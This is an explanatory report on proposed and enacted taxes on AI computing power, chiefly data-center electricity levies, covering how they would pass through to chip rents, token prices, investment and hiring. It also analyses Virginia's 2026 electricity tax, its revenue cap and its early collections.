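# Taxes on AI computing power: how they would reach investment, deployment and hiring

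## What is a levy on compute, and what decisions is it meant to reach?

A compute levy is a tax or charge on the computing power that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and to run them. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The levy can also fall on something that tracks computing power closely, such as a data center's electricity, chips or receipts. Both training and inference need large numbers of specialized chips in buildings with heavy power supplies, so a tax office can count physical goods and metered services. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data-center electricity. Members of Congress proposed several federal versions during 2026. Many supporters expect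 such a tax to raise money and also to change what companies build, how much AI businesses use and whether they keep hiring people.

### Where a tax can fall

The supply chain starts with power companies, which sell electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and chip companies such as Nvidia. Data-center operators buy from both. The biggest operators, known as hyperscalers, are a handful of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, that own and run most big data centers. Some of them are also cloud providers, which rent computing power to other firms. A model company such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents computing power or builds its own, trains a model, and sells access to it. Business customers usually pay by the token, a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one. Deployment means putting the model to work, for example in a law firm or a call center.

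Legislators could tax almost any of these transactions. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts the options by who would pay. A law firm's guide, Squire Patton Boggs' *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?*, describes a further one, a tax on computation itself, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. Leaving out general tax reforms and taxes on data or layoffs, the main places to charge are these:

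| Taxable point | What the tax office counts | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours a data center uses | Data-center operator |
| Chips | Value of AI processors bought, imported or exported | Operator, importer or exporter |
| Capacity | The facility itself, or the power it reserves | Operator |
| Data-center receipts | The operator's sales | Operator |
| Cloud computing | Price of rented computing power | Cloud provider or its customer |
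| Computation | FLOPs in training or running a model | Model company |
| Tokens | Number of tokens, or the bill for them | Model company or its customer |
| AI revenue | Sales of AI products | Model company |

Where the tax is applied determines which activity it affects first. An electricity tax raises the cost of both training and inference. It also raises the cost of hosting ordinary websites in the same data center because, as Faivre and Cen point out, it is easy to meter the center's power but hard to work out how much of it served AI. A tax on training computation affects companies that develop models, while a token tax affects companies that use them.

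### From robot tax to compute tax

The idea of taxing compute grew out of proposals to tax robots. In February 2017, Microsoft founder Bill Gates argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so a robot that takes over the work should be taxed at a similar level (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). In the same week, the European Parliament rejected a tax on robot owners that would have paid to support or retrain displaced workers (Insurance Journal, 2017). South Korea came closest to adopting a robot tax that year, when it reduced a tax break for investment in automation.

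Nobody found a good definition of a robot, and interest shifted to taxing computing power as AI spread through office work. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the Wall Street Journal in the spring of 2026 that the idea of a compute tax had moved from "very select circles" to the mainstream within months, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). As of May 18, nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

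That changed over the summer. By mid-August, Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* listed proposals from three Democrats. Senator Ron Wyden had a plan to tax data centers' gross receipts, Representative Andrea Salinas had a bill to charge data centers above one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and Representative Greg Casar had a bill for a token tax whose rate would depend on unemployment. Republicans have generally been less supportive. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds warned that a tax would send AI development elsewhere, but Senator Josh Hawley called the push "not bad."

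### What proponents want from it

The first aim of a compute levy is to raise revenue. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that taxes on work supply about three quarters of US federal revenue. The Congressional Budget Office, as cited by Bloomberg Government, expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, more of it will be lightly taxed, and a compute levy could replace part of the lost revenue.

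The current proposals are far from replacing payroll tax revenue. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of what payroll taxes bring in. It is also unclear whether AI will create a budget shortfall. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and Patel, describes a working paper by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario, lowering projected debt after three decades by 39 to 49 percentage points of gross domestic product. Debt falls most in the scenario where workers lose jobs and the gains go to those at the top. These are model results and reveal little about how displaced workers would fare, but they weaken the claim that job losses must worsen the federal budget.

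Other proponents want to slow automation. Gates hoped a tax would temporarily slow the spread of robots and pay for other kinds of work, according to Quartz's summary of the original interview, *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*. Opponents mostly accept that a tax would slow AI, and they object for that reason. A levy on compute would apply to a model whether it replaces a clerk or screens molecules. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale whom PYMNTS quotes from the Journal's report, points out that more expensive computing power would also hold back drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection.

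A third group of arguments concerns costs that AI companies impose on other people. Economists call such a cost an externality. A tax that makes the responsible party pay for it is called a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the reasoning in 1920. If a kilowatt-hour of data-center demand costs the neighbors one cent, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour makes the operator take that cost into account. Faivre and Cen give the example of AEP Ohio, a utility that told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data centers. They also cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who extend the reasoning to layoffs. A firm that replaces its staff ignores the spending that other firms lose when those people stop earning. The electricity case is much easier to act on because utilities already meter the power, while nobody measures the lost spending.

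The final argument is that taxes should treat people and machines alike. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) compare a firm that pays $500,000 over ten years for a machine with one that pays an employee the same sum over the same period. US law lets the first firm deduct the whole $500,000 in the year of purchase, while the second deducts wages as it pays them. At the 21 percent federal corporate rate, the first firm saves $105,000 in tax at once and the second saves $10,500 a year. At 5 percent interest, those ten yearly savings are worth about $85,000 today. Employers also owe payroll taxes on wages but not on machines.

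Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, group token and FLOP taxes with robot taxes, which they define as taxes that restore neutrality between human and automated labor. A token tax fits that definition only partly. A business that rents AI by the token deducts each bill as it pays, just as it deducts wages, so the data center's owner gets the early write-off, and the business benefits only through a lower price. Changing the depreciation rules would address that part of the imbalance more directly than taxing tokens. A token tax could still offset the remaining difference in payroll taxes.

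### From a tax bill to a hiring decision

A few quantities determine how far a levy's effects reach down the chain. For example, suppose a model company sells a million tokens for $10 and the government imposes a $1 tax.

A $1 tax on a million tokens priced at $10 is a specific tax if the law fixes it at $1 per million tokens, and an ad valorem tax if the law sets it at 10 percent of the price. If the price drops to $2, the specific tax is still $1, now half the price, while the ad valorem tax falls to 20 cents. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a specific tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reported. Irwin and colleagues favor an ad valorem tax, set as a percentage of the provider's bill.

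Pass-through is the share of a tax that buyers pay through a higher price. If a $1 tax leads the company to raise its price from $10 to $10.80, pass-through is 80 percent. Incidence is how the burden of the tax is divided. In this example, the customer bears 80 cents and the company 20, regardless of which of them sends the money to the government. Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. If the 8 percent price rise cuts customers' use by 4 percent, the elasticity of demand is −0.5.

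These quantities are connected. In a competitive market with a small tax,

pass-through = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + size of the elasticity of demand).

With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of −0.5, buyers bear 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 percent, of the tax, as in the example. The side of the market that can less easily change its behavior bears more of the tax.

Elasticity also determines whether a levy is better suited to raising money or to slowing AI. Gordon and Patel argue that these aims conflict, and a simple example supports them. If a 10 percent tax on $100 billion of AI sales is passed on in full to buyers and the elasticity of demand is −0.2, use falls by 2 percent and the government collects $9.8 billion. At an elasticity of −3, use falls by about 30 percent and the government collects about $7 billion.

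Economists use the word transmission for the steps by which a policy change alters what firms and households do, most often when they discuss interest rates. For a compute levy the steps run as follows:

levy → price of compute → price of AI services → investment, use and hiring

The effect of a levy can weaken at each step between the data center and the customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a levy adds 5 percent to the cost of compute, that compute makes up half the cost of an AI service, and that sellers pass on 80 percent of the increase. The price of the service then rises by 5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2 percent. If each 1 percent rise in price reduces use by 0.5 percent (an elasticity of −0.5), businesses use 1 percent less AI.

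A tax on compute can reduce investment even if it doesn't raise prices. If data-center owners absorb the tax, their customers have no reason to cut back, but each new data center earns less, and some planned ones may no longer be profitable. If owners pass the tax on, their margins hold up but they lose some sales. Passing on only part of the tax therefore reduces its effect on customers and increases its effect on data-center construction.

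A token tax changes how businesses use AI only if businesses pay it, and the proposals disagree on whether they should. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumer chatbots but exempt AI that firms use in production, so as not to discourage investment, and Irwin and colleagues agree. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed nearly the opposite, a token tax on large-scale corporate use that spares consumers. A tax with the economists' exemption could raise money, but it would not affect the decision that worries people most, whether a company gives a task to a model or to an employee.

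The last effect is on hiring, and even its direction is uncertain. Where AI replaces workers, a higher price for it gives firms a reason to keep people on. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that AI has so far made employees more productive rather than replacing them. Where that is true, more expensive AI makes each employee less productive, and a firm may hire fewer of them. Spending the tax revenue could also add jobs, even if no company changed its use of AI. Casar's bill would put the proceeds of its token tax into work such as child care and housing construction.

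## How much does a tax on electricity add to the price of AI?

At the rates legislators have proposed, a tax on data-center electricity adds very little to the price of AI. A charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour (kWh) would make an AI chip roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percent more expensive to rent, because electricity is a small part of what the rent pays for. The first link in the chain, from the levy to the price of compute, comes down to one formula:

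percentage rise in the price of compute = levy per kWh × kWh per chip-hour × pass-through ÷ price per chip-hour

Cloud providers usually rent out AI chips by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, uses 1.4 kWh per chip-hour. The calculations here assume that operators pass on 100 percent of the tax, because pass-through is the hardest of these numbers to find. If operators absorb half the tax, every percentage below halves.

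Suppose this chip rents for $2.50 an hour and the tax is 1.1 cents per kWh. At 1.4 kWh an hour, the operator owes about 1.5 cents in tax, or 0.6 percent of the rent. The tax would have to be about 18 cents per kWh to raise the rent by 10 percent, which is far more than American industry pays for the electricity itself. *Cryptocarbon* (Hebous and Vernon 2023), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper on crypto mining, equates a 3-cent tax with 29 percent of the average US industrial price, which implies a price of about 10 cents per kWh.

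### What chips draw and what they rent for

The 1.4 kilowatts in the example is about right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that many companies still rent. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, and cooling and electrical losses add perhaps a tenth. The H200 draws about the same. Calculated the same way, the newer B200 draws about 2.0 kilowatts, and 2.2 is a reasonable allowance for the B300. These figures overstate the tax somewhat because they are based on maximum ratings, and chips rarely run at full power.

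Rents for GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that runs most AI) are much less certain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices for November 28 of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. These are "implied" prices, and the article does not name the index behind them. The H100 figure is plausible because it falls between two mid-October measures reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53.

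The B200 figure is harder to accept, because the chip research firm SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026, alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Either the rent more than doubled in seven months or the two measures cover different things, and probably both are partly true. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents rose during 2026. But the SemiAnalysis index averages prices from many kinds of provider and gives the largest clouds more weight, so a few desperate buyers on a spot market would hardly move it. The table therefore includes both prices for the B200. It assumes electricity at 10 cents per kWh.

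| Chip | Power with cooling | Rent per hour | Electricity as a share of rent | Rise in rent from a 1.1-cent tax | Tax per kWh needed for a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip | 1.4 kW | $2.50 | 5.6% | 0.6% | 18 cents |
| H100 | 1.4 kW | $2.95 | 4.7% | 0.5% | 21 cents |
| H200 | 1.4 kW | $6.88 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 49 cents |
| B200, April price | 2.0 kW | $3.68 | 5.4% | 0.6% | 18 cents |
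| B200, November price | 2.0 kW | $9.52 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 48 cents |
| B300 | 2.2 kW | $10.85 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 49 cents |

Uncertainty about rents considerably affects the exact percentage, but the tax adds little to the price even at the lowest rents. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for the H100 bottomed out at around $1.45 an hour in late 2025, and at that rent a 1.1-cent tax adds just over 1 percent.

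Rent includes the provider's profit, which has probably been large for the newest chips, so electricity makes up more of an owner's cost than of a renter's bill. The investor newsletter Temple 8 puts the purchase price of a B200 at about $40,000 in late 2025. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is 91 cents an hour, against 20 cents for electricity. Electricity is then 18 percent of the total, and a 1.1-cent tax adds 2 percent. That estimate is too high because it leaves out the building, the networking equipment, the staff and the interest, but it shows how much the percentage could rise if competition pushed rents down close to cost.

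Rents may already be falling. By late November, sellers had more computing power than they could place, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Falling rents would make a given tax a larger percentage of the price, but also harder to notice. In the week to November 28, though, EconoTimes reported that rent rose 2.1 percent for the H100 and 14.7 percent for the H200. A customer would struggle to pick out a tax of half a percent among changes of that size.

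How much an electricity tax adds to the price of AI depends on electricity's share of total costs. *Power Hungry*, another IMF working paper, reports that electricity costs at vertically integrated AI companies nearly doubled, but those companies were also buying far more chips, so electricity's share did not necessarily rise.

### The Salinas bill

Of the federal proposals, the formula is easiest to apply to Representative Andrea Salinas's 1-cent tax on data centers above 1 megawatt. Her bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which Leddy lists as H.R. 10102, covers any facility of that size that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information, whether or not it runs AI. The tax also applies to electricity that a data center generates on site, so operators can't avoid it by producing their own power.

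The bill would add 1.4 cents an hour to the cost of the illustrative chip, or just under 0.6 percent. An H100 at November's rent would cost 0.5 percent more, and a B300 would cost 0.2 percent more.

The tax is large in dollars but small as a share of revenue. At full use, a 100-megawatt data center would owe $8.76 million a year and a 1-gigawatt one $87.6 million, according to the trade publication Techstrong IT. A gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100s, which would bring in more than $18 billion a year if rented out around the clock at $2.95 an hour each. The $87.6 million tax would be the same 0.5 percent of that revenue.

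The bill has no tax-free allowance, so a data center that grows past 1 megawatt, enough for about 700 H100s, starts paying on all its electricity. A site just over that threshold would owe about $88,000 a year at full use. A few operators might stay just below it, but developers seem unlikely to redesign a large project to avoid the tax.

The projected revenue of $1.76 billion a year is most likely too low. According to the press release from Salinas's office, *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), the projection is based on current electricity use. At 1 cent per kWh, $1.76 billion corresponds to 176 billion kWh, or an average draw of about 20 gigawatts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that US data centers used the same amount in 2023, so the "current" figure is probably about three years old. Data centers have grown a great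 deal since then, and the laboratory expected them to use between 325 and 580 billion kWh a year by 2028, which would bring in $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion. However, the 176 billion kWh seems to include data centers too small to pay the tax, which would reduce the revenue.

The bill divides the revenue equally among funds for land conservation, affordable housing, hazardous-waste cleanup, highways and energy loan guarantees. None of it is set aside for people who lose work to AI. The tax would add about half a percent to the price of compute, which would do little to protect jobs. It makes more sense as a way to raise a modest sum from a growing industry.

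### Rates that would cover the pollution

Salinas's round figure of 1 cent is below the rate that IMF economists estimate would make data centers pay for the damage their electricity does. Hebous and Vernon-Lin (2024), in *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging*, put that rate at 3.2 cents per kWh for climate damage alone and 5.2 cents with air pollution included.

The method comes from the crypto-mining paper, and it starts from a target. Hebous and Vernon take the carbon price that would keep global warming to 2°C, about $75 per ton of carbon dioxide, and multiply it by the carbon dioxide released in generating one kWh:

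tax per kWh = carbon price per ton × tons of carbon dioxide per kWh

Crypto miners' electricity releases an average of 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh, which comes to 4.5 cents per kWh at $75 per tonne. The cost of local air pollution, mainly the dollar value assigned to deaths from fine particles in the air, adds another 4.2 cents.

Data centers get a lower rate because they tend to be in places with cleaner electricity. The 2024 article mentions a carbon price of $85 a ton by 2030. At $75 to $85 a ton, a rate of 3.2 cents per kWh implies emissions of about 0.4 kilograms per kWh, slightly less than a gas-fired plant releases. The remaining 2 cents is the charge for air pollution.

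Put through the formula, these rates give larger but still small increases:

| Chip | 1 cent (Salinas) | 3.2 cents (climate) | 5.2 cents (climate and air pollution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip, $2.50 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| H100, $2.95 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| B300, $10.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

A tax of 3.2 cents would raise a data center's electricity bill by about a third, but a customer renting H100s would pay 1.5 percent more.

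The same kind of tax would affect crypto mining much more than AI, because electricity is miners' main cost. Miners pay around 5 cents per kWh, so a 4.5-cent tax nearly doubles their electricity price. In Hebous and Vernon's model, which assumes that they bear the tax, miners use 45 percent less electricity because the least efficient machines are no longer worth running. An AI operator earning $2.95 an hour from an H100 would keep running it, since the tax adds only 6 cents an hour.

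The IMF rates depend heavily on how the power is generated. For miners, the combined charge for climate and air pollution would be 16.5 cents per kWh on coal power, 4.7 cents on gas, and 2.4 cents on an even mix of gas and renewables. A flat tax is the same for every power source, so it gives a data center no reason to buy cleaner electricity. Hebous and Vernon-Lin suggest credits for operators that contract for zero-emission power, though they would prefer a carbon price on the whole economy.

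More recent work suggests that the damage may be greater than the IMF rates imply. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that US data centers cause about $25 billion a year in pollution and climate damage (range $10 billion to $33 billion). Muller built the estimate up from about 2,800 facilities operating in 2025. Spread over the 176 billion kWh behind Salinas's projection, $25 billion comes to 14 cents per kWh. Data centers used more electricity than that in 2025, so the true figure is lower. At 250 billion kWh, for instance, it would be 10 cents.

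Some of the gap with the IMF arises because Muller and the IMF economists value carbon differently. Muller uses an estimate of the harm that each additional ton does, while the IMF economists use the price needed to reach a temperature target, and the two values can differ widely.

Even a tax of 14 cents would raise the rent of an H100 by only 6.6 percent and that of a B300 by 2.8 percent. Muller similarly estimates that the damage equals about 5 percent of the value the industry adds to the economy. The share varies widely by state, and in some states the damage exceeds the value of everything the industry produces there. A single national rate would therefore be much too low in some places and too high in others. But a strict tax meant to cover pollution would still make AI only a few percent more expensive.

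### From chip-hours to tokens

Few businesses rent chips themselves. For those that pay for tokens or a subscription, the tax raises the price by an even smaller percentage. With the same invented figures as before (compute at half the cost of the service, 80 percent pass-through), a 0.5 percent rise in the price of compute raises the price of the service by 0.2 percent, or 4 cents on a $20 monthly subscription.

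The tax on a single task is tiny and tends to get smaller. According to Temple 8, an H100 produces about 3,000 tokens per second and a B200 about 12,300. The comparison overstates the B200's advantage because that chip was using less precise arithmetic, and speeds vary enormously with model size. Still, the figures are good enough to illustrate how more efficient chips reduce the tax per task when electricity is taxed per kWh.

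At 3,000 tokens per second, an H100 takes six minutes and uses 0.13 kWh to produce a million tokens, so a tax of 1 cent per kWh adds 0.13 cents. A B200 uses only 0.045 kWh for the same output, which reduces the tax to 0.045 cents. If a better model then does the job with half the computation, the tax falls by half. A tax fixed per kWh therefore adds less to the cost of each task as engineers reduce electricity use, which they have strong reasons to do even without a tax.

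The tax also shrinks as a percentage of the cost if electricity use per token falls faster than rent per token. At November's rents, a million tokens cost about 27 cents to produce on an H100 and 21 cents on a B200. Both figures fall within the range of 12 to 35 cents in Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), a study of businesses that run freely downloadable models on rented chips. Moving to the newer chip cuts electricity per token by two thirds but rent per token by only a fifth, so the tax falls from 0.5 percent of the cost to 0.2 percent. A more efficient model reduces electricity and chip time by the same proportion, so the percentage stays the same.

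Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to efficiency. The H100's rental price on the SemiAnalysis index dropped from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the chip's power draw stayed the same. A 1-cent tax would have been 0.2 percent of the rental price at the start of that period and 0.5 percent by the end. Something similar may be happening with tokens. Phillips attributes the plunge in token prices during 2026 to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and a price war does not save electricity.

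The tax would have to be much larger to matter. At the $10 per million tokens that a model company might charge, 0.13 cents is about a hundredth of 1 percent of the price. The largest models need far more computation per token than these speeds suggest, but even if a model used 20 times as much electricity, the tax would be only 2.6 cents on a $10 sale, about a quarter of 1 percent. A tax charged directly on tokens would avoid this dilution because it would apply to the sale itself.

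The government's revenue could grow even as the tax on each task shrinks, because businesses have been using many more tokens as prices fall. A business that replaced its H100s with B200s and then ran ten times as many tasks would use, and be taxed on, about three and a half times as much electricity as before. But Salinas's bill fixes the rate at 1 cent with no adjustment for inflation, so that revenue would slowly lose value. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, the cent would be worth about three quarters of what it is today.

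## What has happened where data-center electricity is taxed?

Virginia began taxing data-center electricity in July 2026 and had collected $91.4 million by the end of October. There is no sign yet that operators have used less power because of it. Since the tax adds only about half a percent to the rent of an H100, any response would be hard to spot even with years of data. Sweden, Norway and Finland have imposed larger increases by withdrawing tax discounts, and Kazakhstan has taxed crypto miners, who care far more about the price of power than AI companies do. In each of these places something else changed at about the same time, so the effect of the tax is hard to isolate.

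### How Virginia's tax works

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), an item in the state budget, charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on all the electricity each data center consumes from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2028. It covers facilities that mainly store, manage and process digital data and have equipment to handle at least 1 megawatt of power, but not those that mainly provide internet access or communications services. Like Salinas's federal bill, the tax applies whether or not a facility runs AI.

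The law counts anyone who owns, operates or occupies a data center as an operator, so one building can have several. In that case, the company responsible for the utility account owes the tax. A landlord may therefore owe it in one building and a cloud company in another, even if the servers are identical. Landlords who hold the account will probably recover most of the tax, because data-center leases commonly charge tenants for the power they use. The law makes this easier by requiring the electricity supplier to list the tax separately on the operator's bill, though customers who rent chips by the hour don't see that line.

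Passing the tax on to that customer is harder, because Virginia's data centers compete with those in other states. Amazon has long charged the same for most of its rented servers in Virginia and Ohio. Comparing the two price lists after July 2026 would be a simple way to test whether it passes the tax on to customers in Virginia. If Virginia's prices stay level with Ohio's, Amazon is either absorbing the tax or spreading it across customers everywhere.

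Operators also owe the tax on power they generate themselves. This matters because some developers already run gas turbines on site rather than wait years for a grid connection. Operators report their use every quarter to Virginia's environmental agency, which checks the figures with the State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator.

### What the cap does to the incentive

Virginia can keep no more than $600 million a year from the tax. The regulator refunds anything above that, less its administrative costs, in the following fiscal year. Each operator's refund is proportional to the tax it paid and earns no interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* calls the arrangement "rather unusual". The arrangement changes how the tax affects incentives.

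At 1.1 cents per kWh, $600 million is the tax on about 54.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh), an average load of about 6.2 gigawatts. Below that level, each extra kWh costs an operator 1.1 cents. Above it, the industry as a whole pays $600 million however much it uses, and the refund divides that sum according to use:

operator's net tax = $600 million × operator's use ÷ total use

An operator can still raise its own bill by using more, because its share of the total goes up. If E is total use and s is the operator's share of it, then

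extra tax per extra kWh = ($600 million ÷ E) × (1 − s)

The first part of the formula is the average net tax per kWh, which falls as the industry grows. The formula includes (1 − s) because extra use lowers that average for everyone, so a large operator saves tax on all the power it was already using.

For example, suppose Virginia's data centers use 70 TWh in a year and one company accounts for 30 percent of it. After refunds, the company owes $180 million. If it uses one more TWh while its competitors' use stays the same, its bill rises by $5.9 million, compared with $11 million if there were no cap. Its competitors' bills fall by a combined $5.9 million. If every operator's use grows by 10 percent, nobody's bill changes.

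| Total use | State keeps | Refunds | Average net tax per kWh | Cost of an extra kWh, operator with 1% of use | Cost of an extra kWh, operator with 30% of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 TWh | $550 million | None | 1.10 cents | 1.10 cents | 1.10 cents |
| Just over 54.5 TWh | $600 million | Almost none | 1.10 cents | 1.09 cents | 0.77 cents |
| 70 TWh | $600 million | $170 million | 0.86 cents | 0.85 cents | 0.60 cents |
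| 100 TWh | $600 million | $500 million | 0.60 cents | 0.59 cents | 0.42 cents |

The table leaves out administrative costs. It also makes the incentive look more clear-cut than it is, because operators won't know whether the industry passed the cap until the year is over. They have to guess, and a sensible guess depends on how fast electricity use is growing. If use were exactly 54.5 TWh in the first year and grew by 15 percent, the second year's refunds would be about $90 million and the average tax would drop to 0.96 cents.

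TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* describes the tax as a Pigouvian instrument. That description fits the rate of 1.1 cents per kWh but fits the cap poorly, because strain on the grid worsens as total load rises, while the charge per kWh falls once load passes 54.5 TWh. The design makes more sense as a way to raise a fixed sum, and the Virginia General Assembly estimated that it would raise exactly $600 million in each of the two years.

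One argument for collecting the money and then giving it back is that the state will learn how much electricity the industry uses and what taxing it could be worth, as Delegate John McAuliff, a Democrat from Northern Virginia, points out in NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers*. That information would help lawmakers decide what to do when the tax expires in 2028. They will also have the regulator's annual reports on data centers' contracted electricity demand, which the Virginia General Assembly ordered to begin in October 2026.

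Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, argues that a state that funds popular programs with taxes on data-center electricity could gain an interest in having more data centers built. This holds below 54.5 TWh. Above that level, the cap prevents another data center from adding to what the state keeps from this tax, although the legislature would have an obvious reason to raise the cap.

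### The tax break Virginia kept

Virginia's electricity tax came out of a dispute over a much larger sum, the sales tax that qualifying data centers are exempt from paying on equipment. According to Virginia Business, the state Senate wanted to repeal the exemption, but Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House of Delegates would not do so without a study of the effect on business. The two sides settled on the electricity tax and left the exemption in place through 2035. TaxProf Blog remarks that this was essentially what the industry's lobbyists had asked for.

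The exemption saved data centers an estimated $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to a state tax department report described in BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. That is more than three times the maximum the electricity tax can raise. Repealing the exemption would have raised less than $1.9 billion, because some operators would have bought their equipment for sites in other states, but it would still have raised more than the electricity tax can.

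The same comparison works for a single chip. Sales tax in Northern Virginia is 6 percent, so the exemption saves an operator about $2,400 on a B200 bought at the $40,000 price used earlier. Running at full power with cooling, the chip uses about 17,500 kWh a year, on which the operator owes $193 in electricity tax. The tax would take more than twelve years to cancel out the exemption. Few operators will keep the chip that long, and the tax expires after two years.

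Together, Virginia's two policies make AI computing power cheaper than it would be if the state taxed servers like other goods and did not tax electricity, because the electricity tax takes back only part of the subsidy from the server exemption. Anyone who cites Virginia as evidence that data centers can thrive under a compute levy should also account for that exemption.

### What the state has collected

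The first payment, due in September, covered electricity used in July and August. The regulator told state senators that it should have produced about $100 million but brought in about $26 million (Scott 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). Officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million for the year (Kutner 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*).

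A drop in electricity use almost certainly doesn't explain the shortfall, because data centers would have had to cut their use by more than half during an AI boom. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million is the tax on 2.4 TWh, which over two months is an average load of 1.6 gigawatts. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute estimated that Virginia's data centers used 33.9 TWh in 2023, an average of 3.9 gigawatts. More likely, much of the tax had not yet reached the state. The regulator had 60 days from the law's passage to issue guidelines, so suppliers may not have known until late August exactly how to apply a tax due in September.

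The October figures support this. Schmidt (2026) reported in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* that Virginia took in $66.5 million that month. This was about half of the growth in the state's general revenue from a year earlier. Some of it was probably late payment for the summer. If all of it were for September's electricity, it would imply a load of 8.4 gigawatts, more than double the 2023 estimate.

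It is less clear whether the legislature estimated the industry's electricity use correctly. If payments run a month behind use, the $91.4 million covers July through September and implies an average load of 3.8 gigawatts. That is far below the 6.2 gigawatts needed to raise $600 million a year, and slightly below the estimate for 2023. Either much of the tax was still unpaid at the end of October, or the projection was too high, or both. The projection is not unreasonable, though, since it requires electricity use to grow about 15 percent a year, from 33.9 TWh in 2023 to 54.5 TWh in fiscal 2027.

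Virginia needs about $64 million a month from November on to reach $600 million by June 30. Eight more months like October would be enough, but a month of electricity use at the projected level yields only $50 million. With a one-month delay, the fiscal year's revenue would cover only eleven months of use, for a total of $550 million, even if the load estimate is right and every late payment arrives. Revenue would then stay below the cap in the first year, and operators would get no refund.

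### Why Virginia can't yet show a response

Operators have so far given little public evidence of changing their plans because of the tax. A company owned by the investment firm Blackstone dropped its part of the Prince William Digital Gateway, a proposed 2,100-acre campus, but TaxProf Blog attributes the withdrawal to organized local opposition and a procedural defect in the rezoning.

Other charges on the same companies are changing too. In August 2026, regulators ordered Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, to shift more of the cost of transmission lines onto data centers. Aton (2026) reports in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* that the decision will probably move hundreds of millions of dollars off the public's bills, an amount in the same range as the tax.

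Starting in January 2027, large customers will also have to pay for at least 85 percent of the distribution and transmission capacity they contract for, and 60 percent of the generation capacity, according to American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would pay for 85 megawatts of distribution and transmission and 60 of generation. This gives developers a strong reason to reserve less, and anyone who looked only at demand before and after 2026 could easily mistake the result for an effect of the tax.

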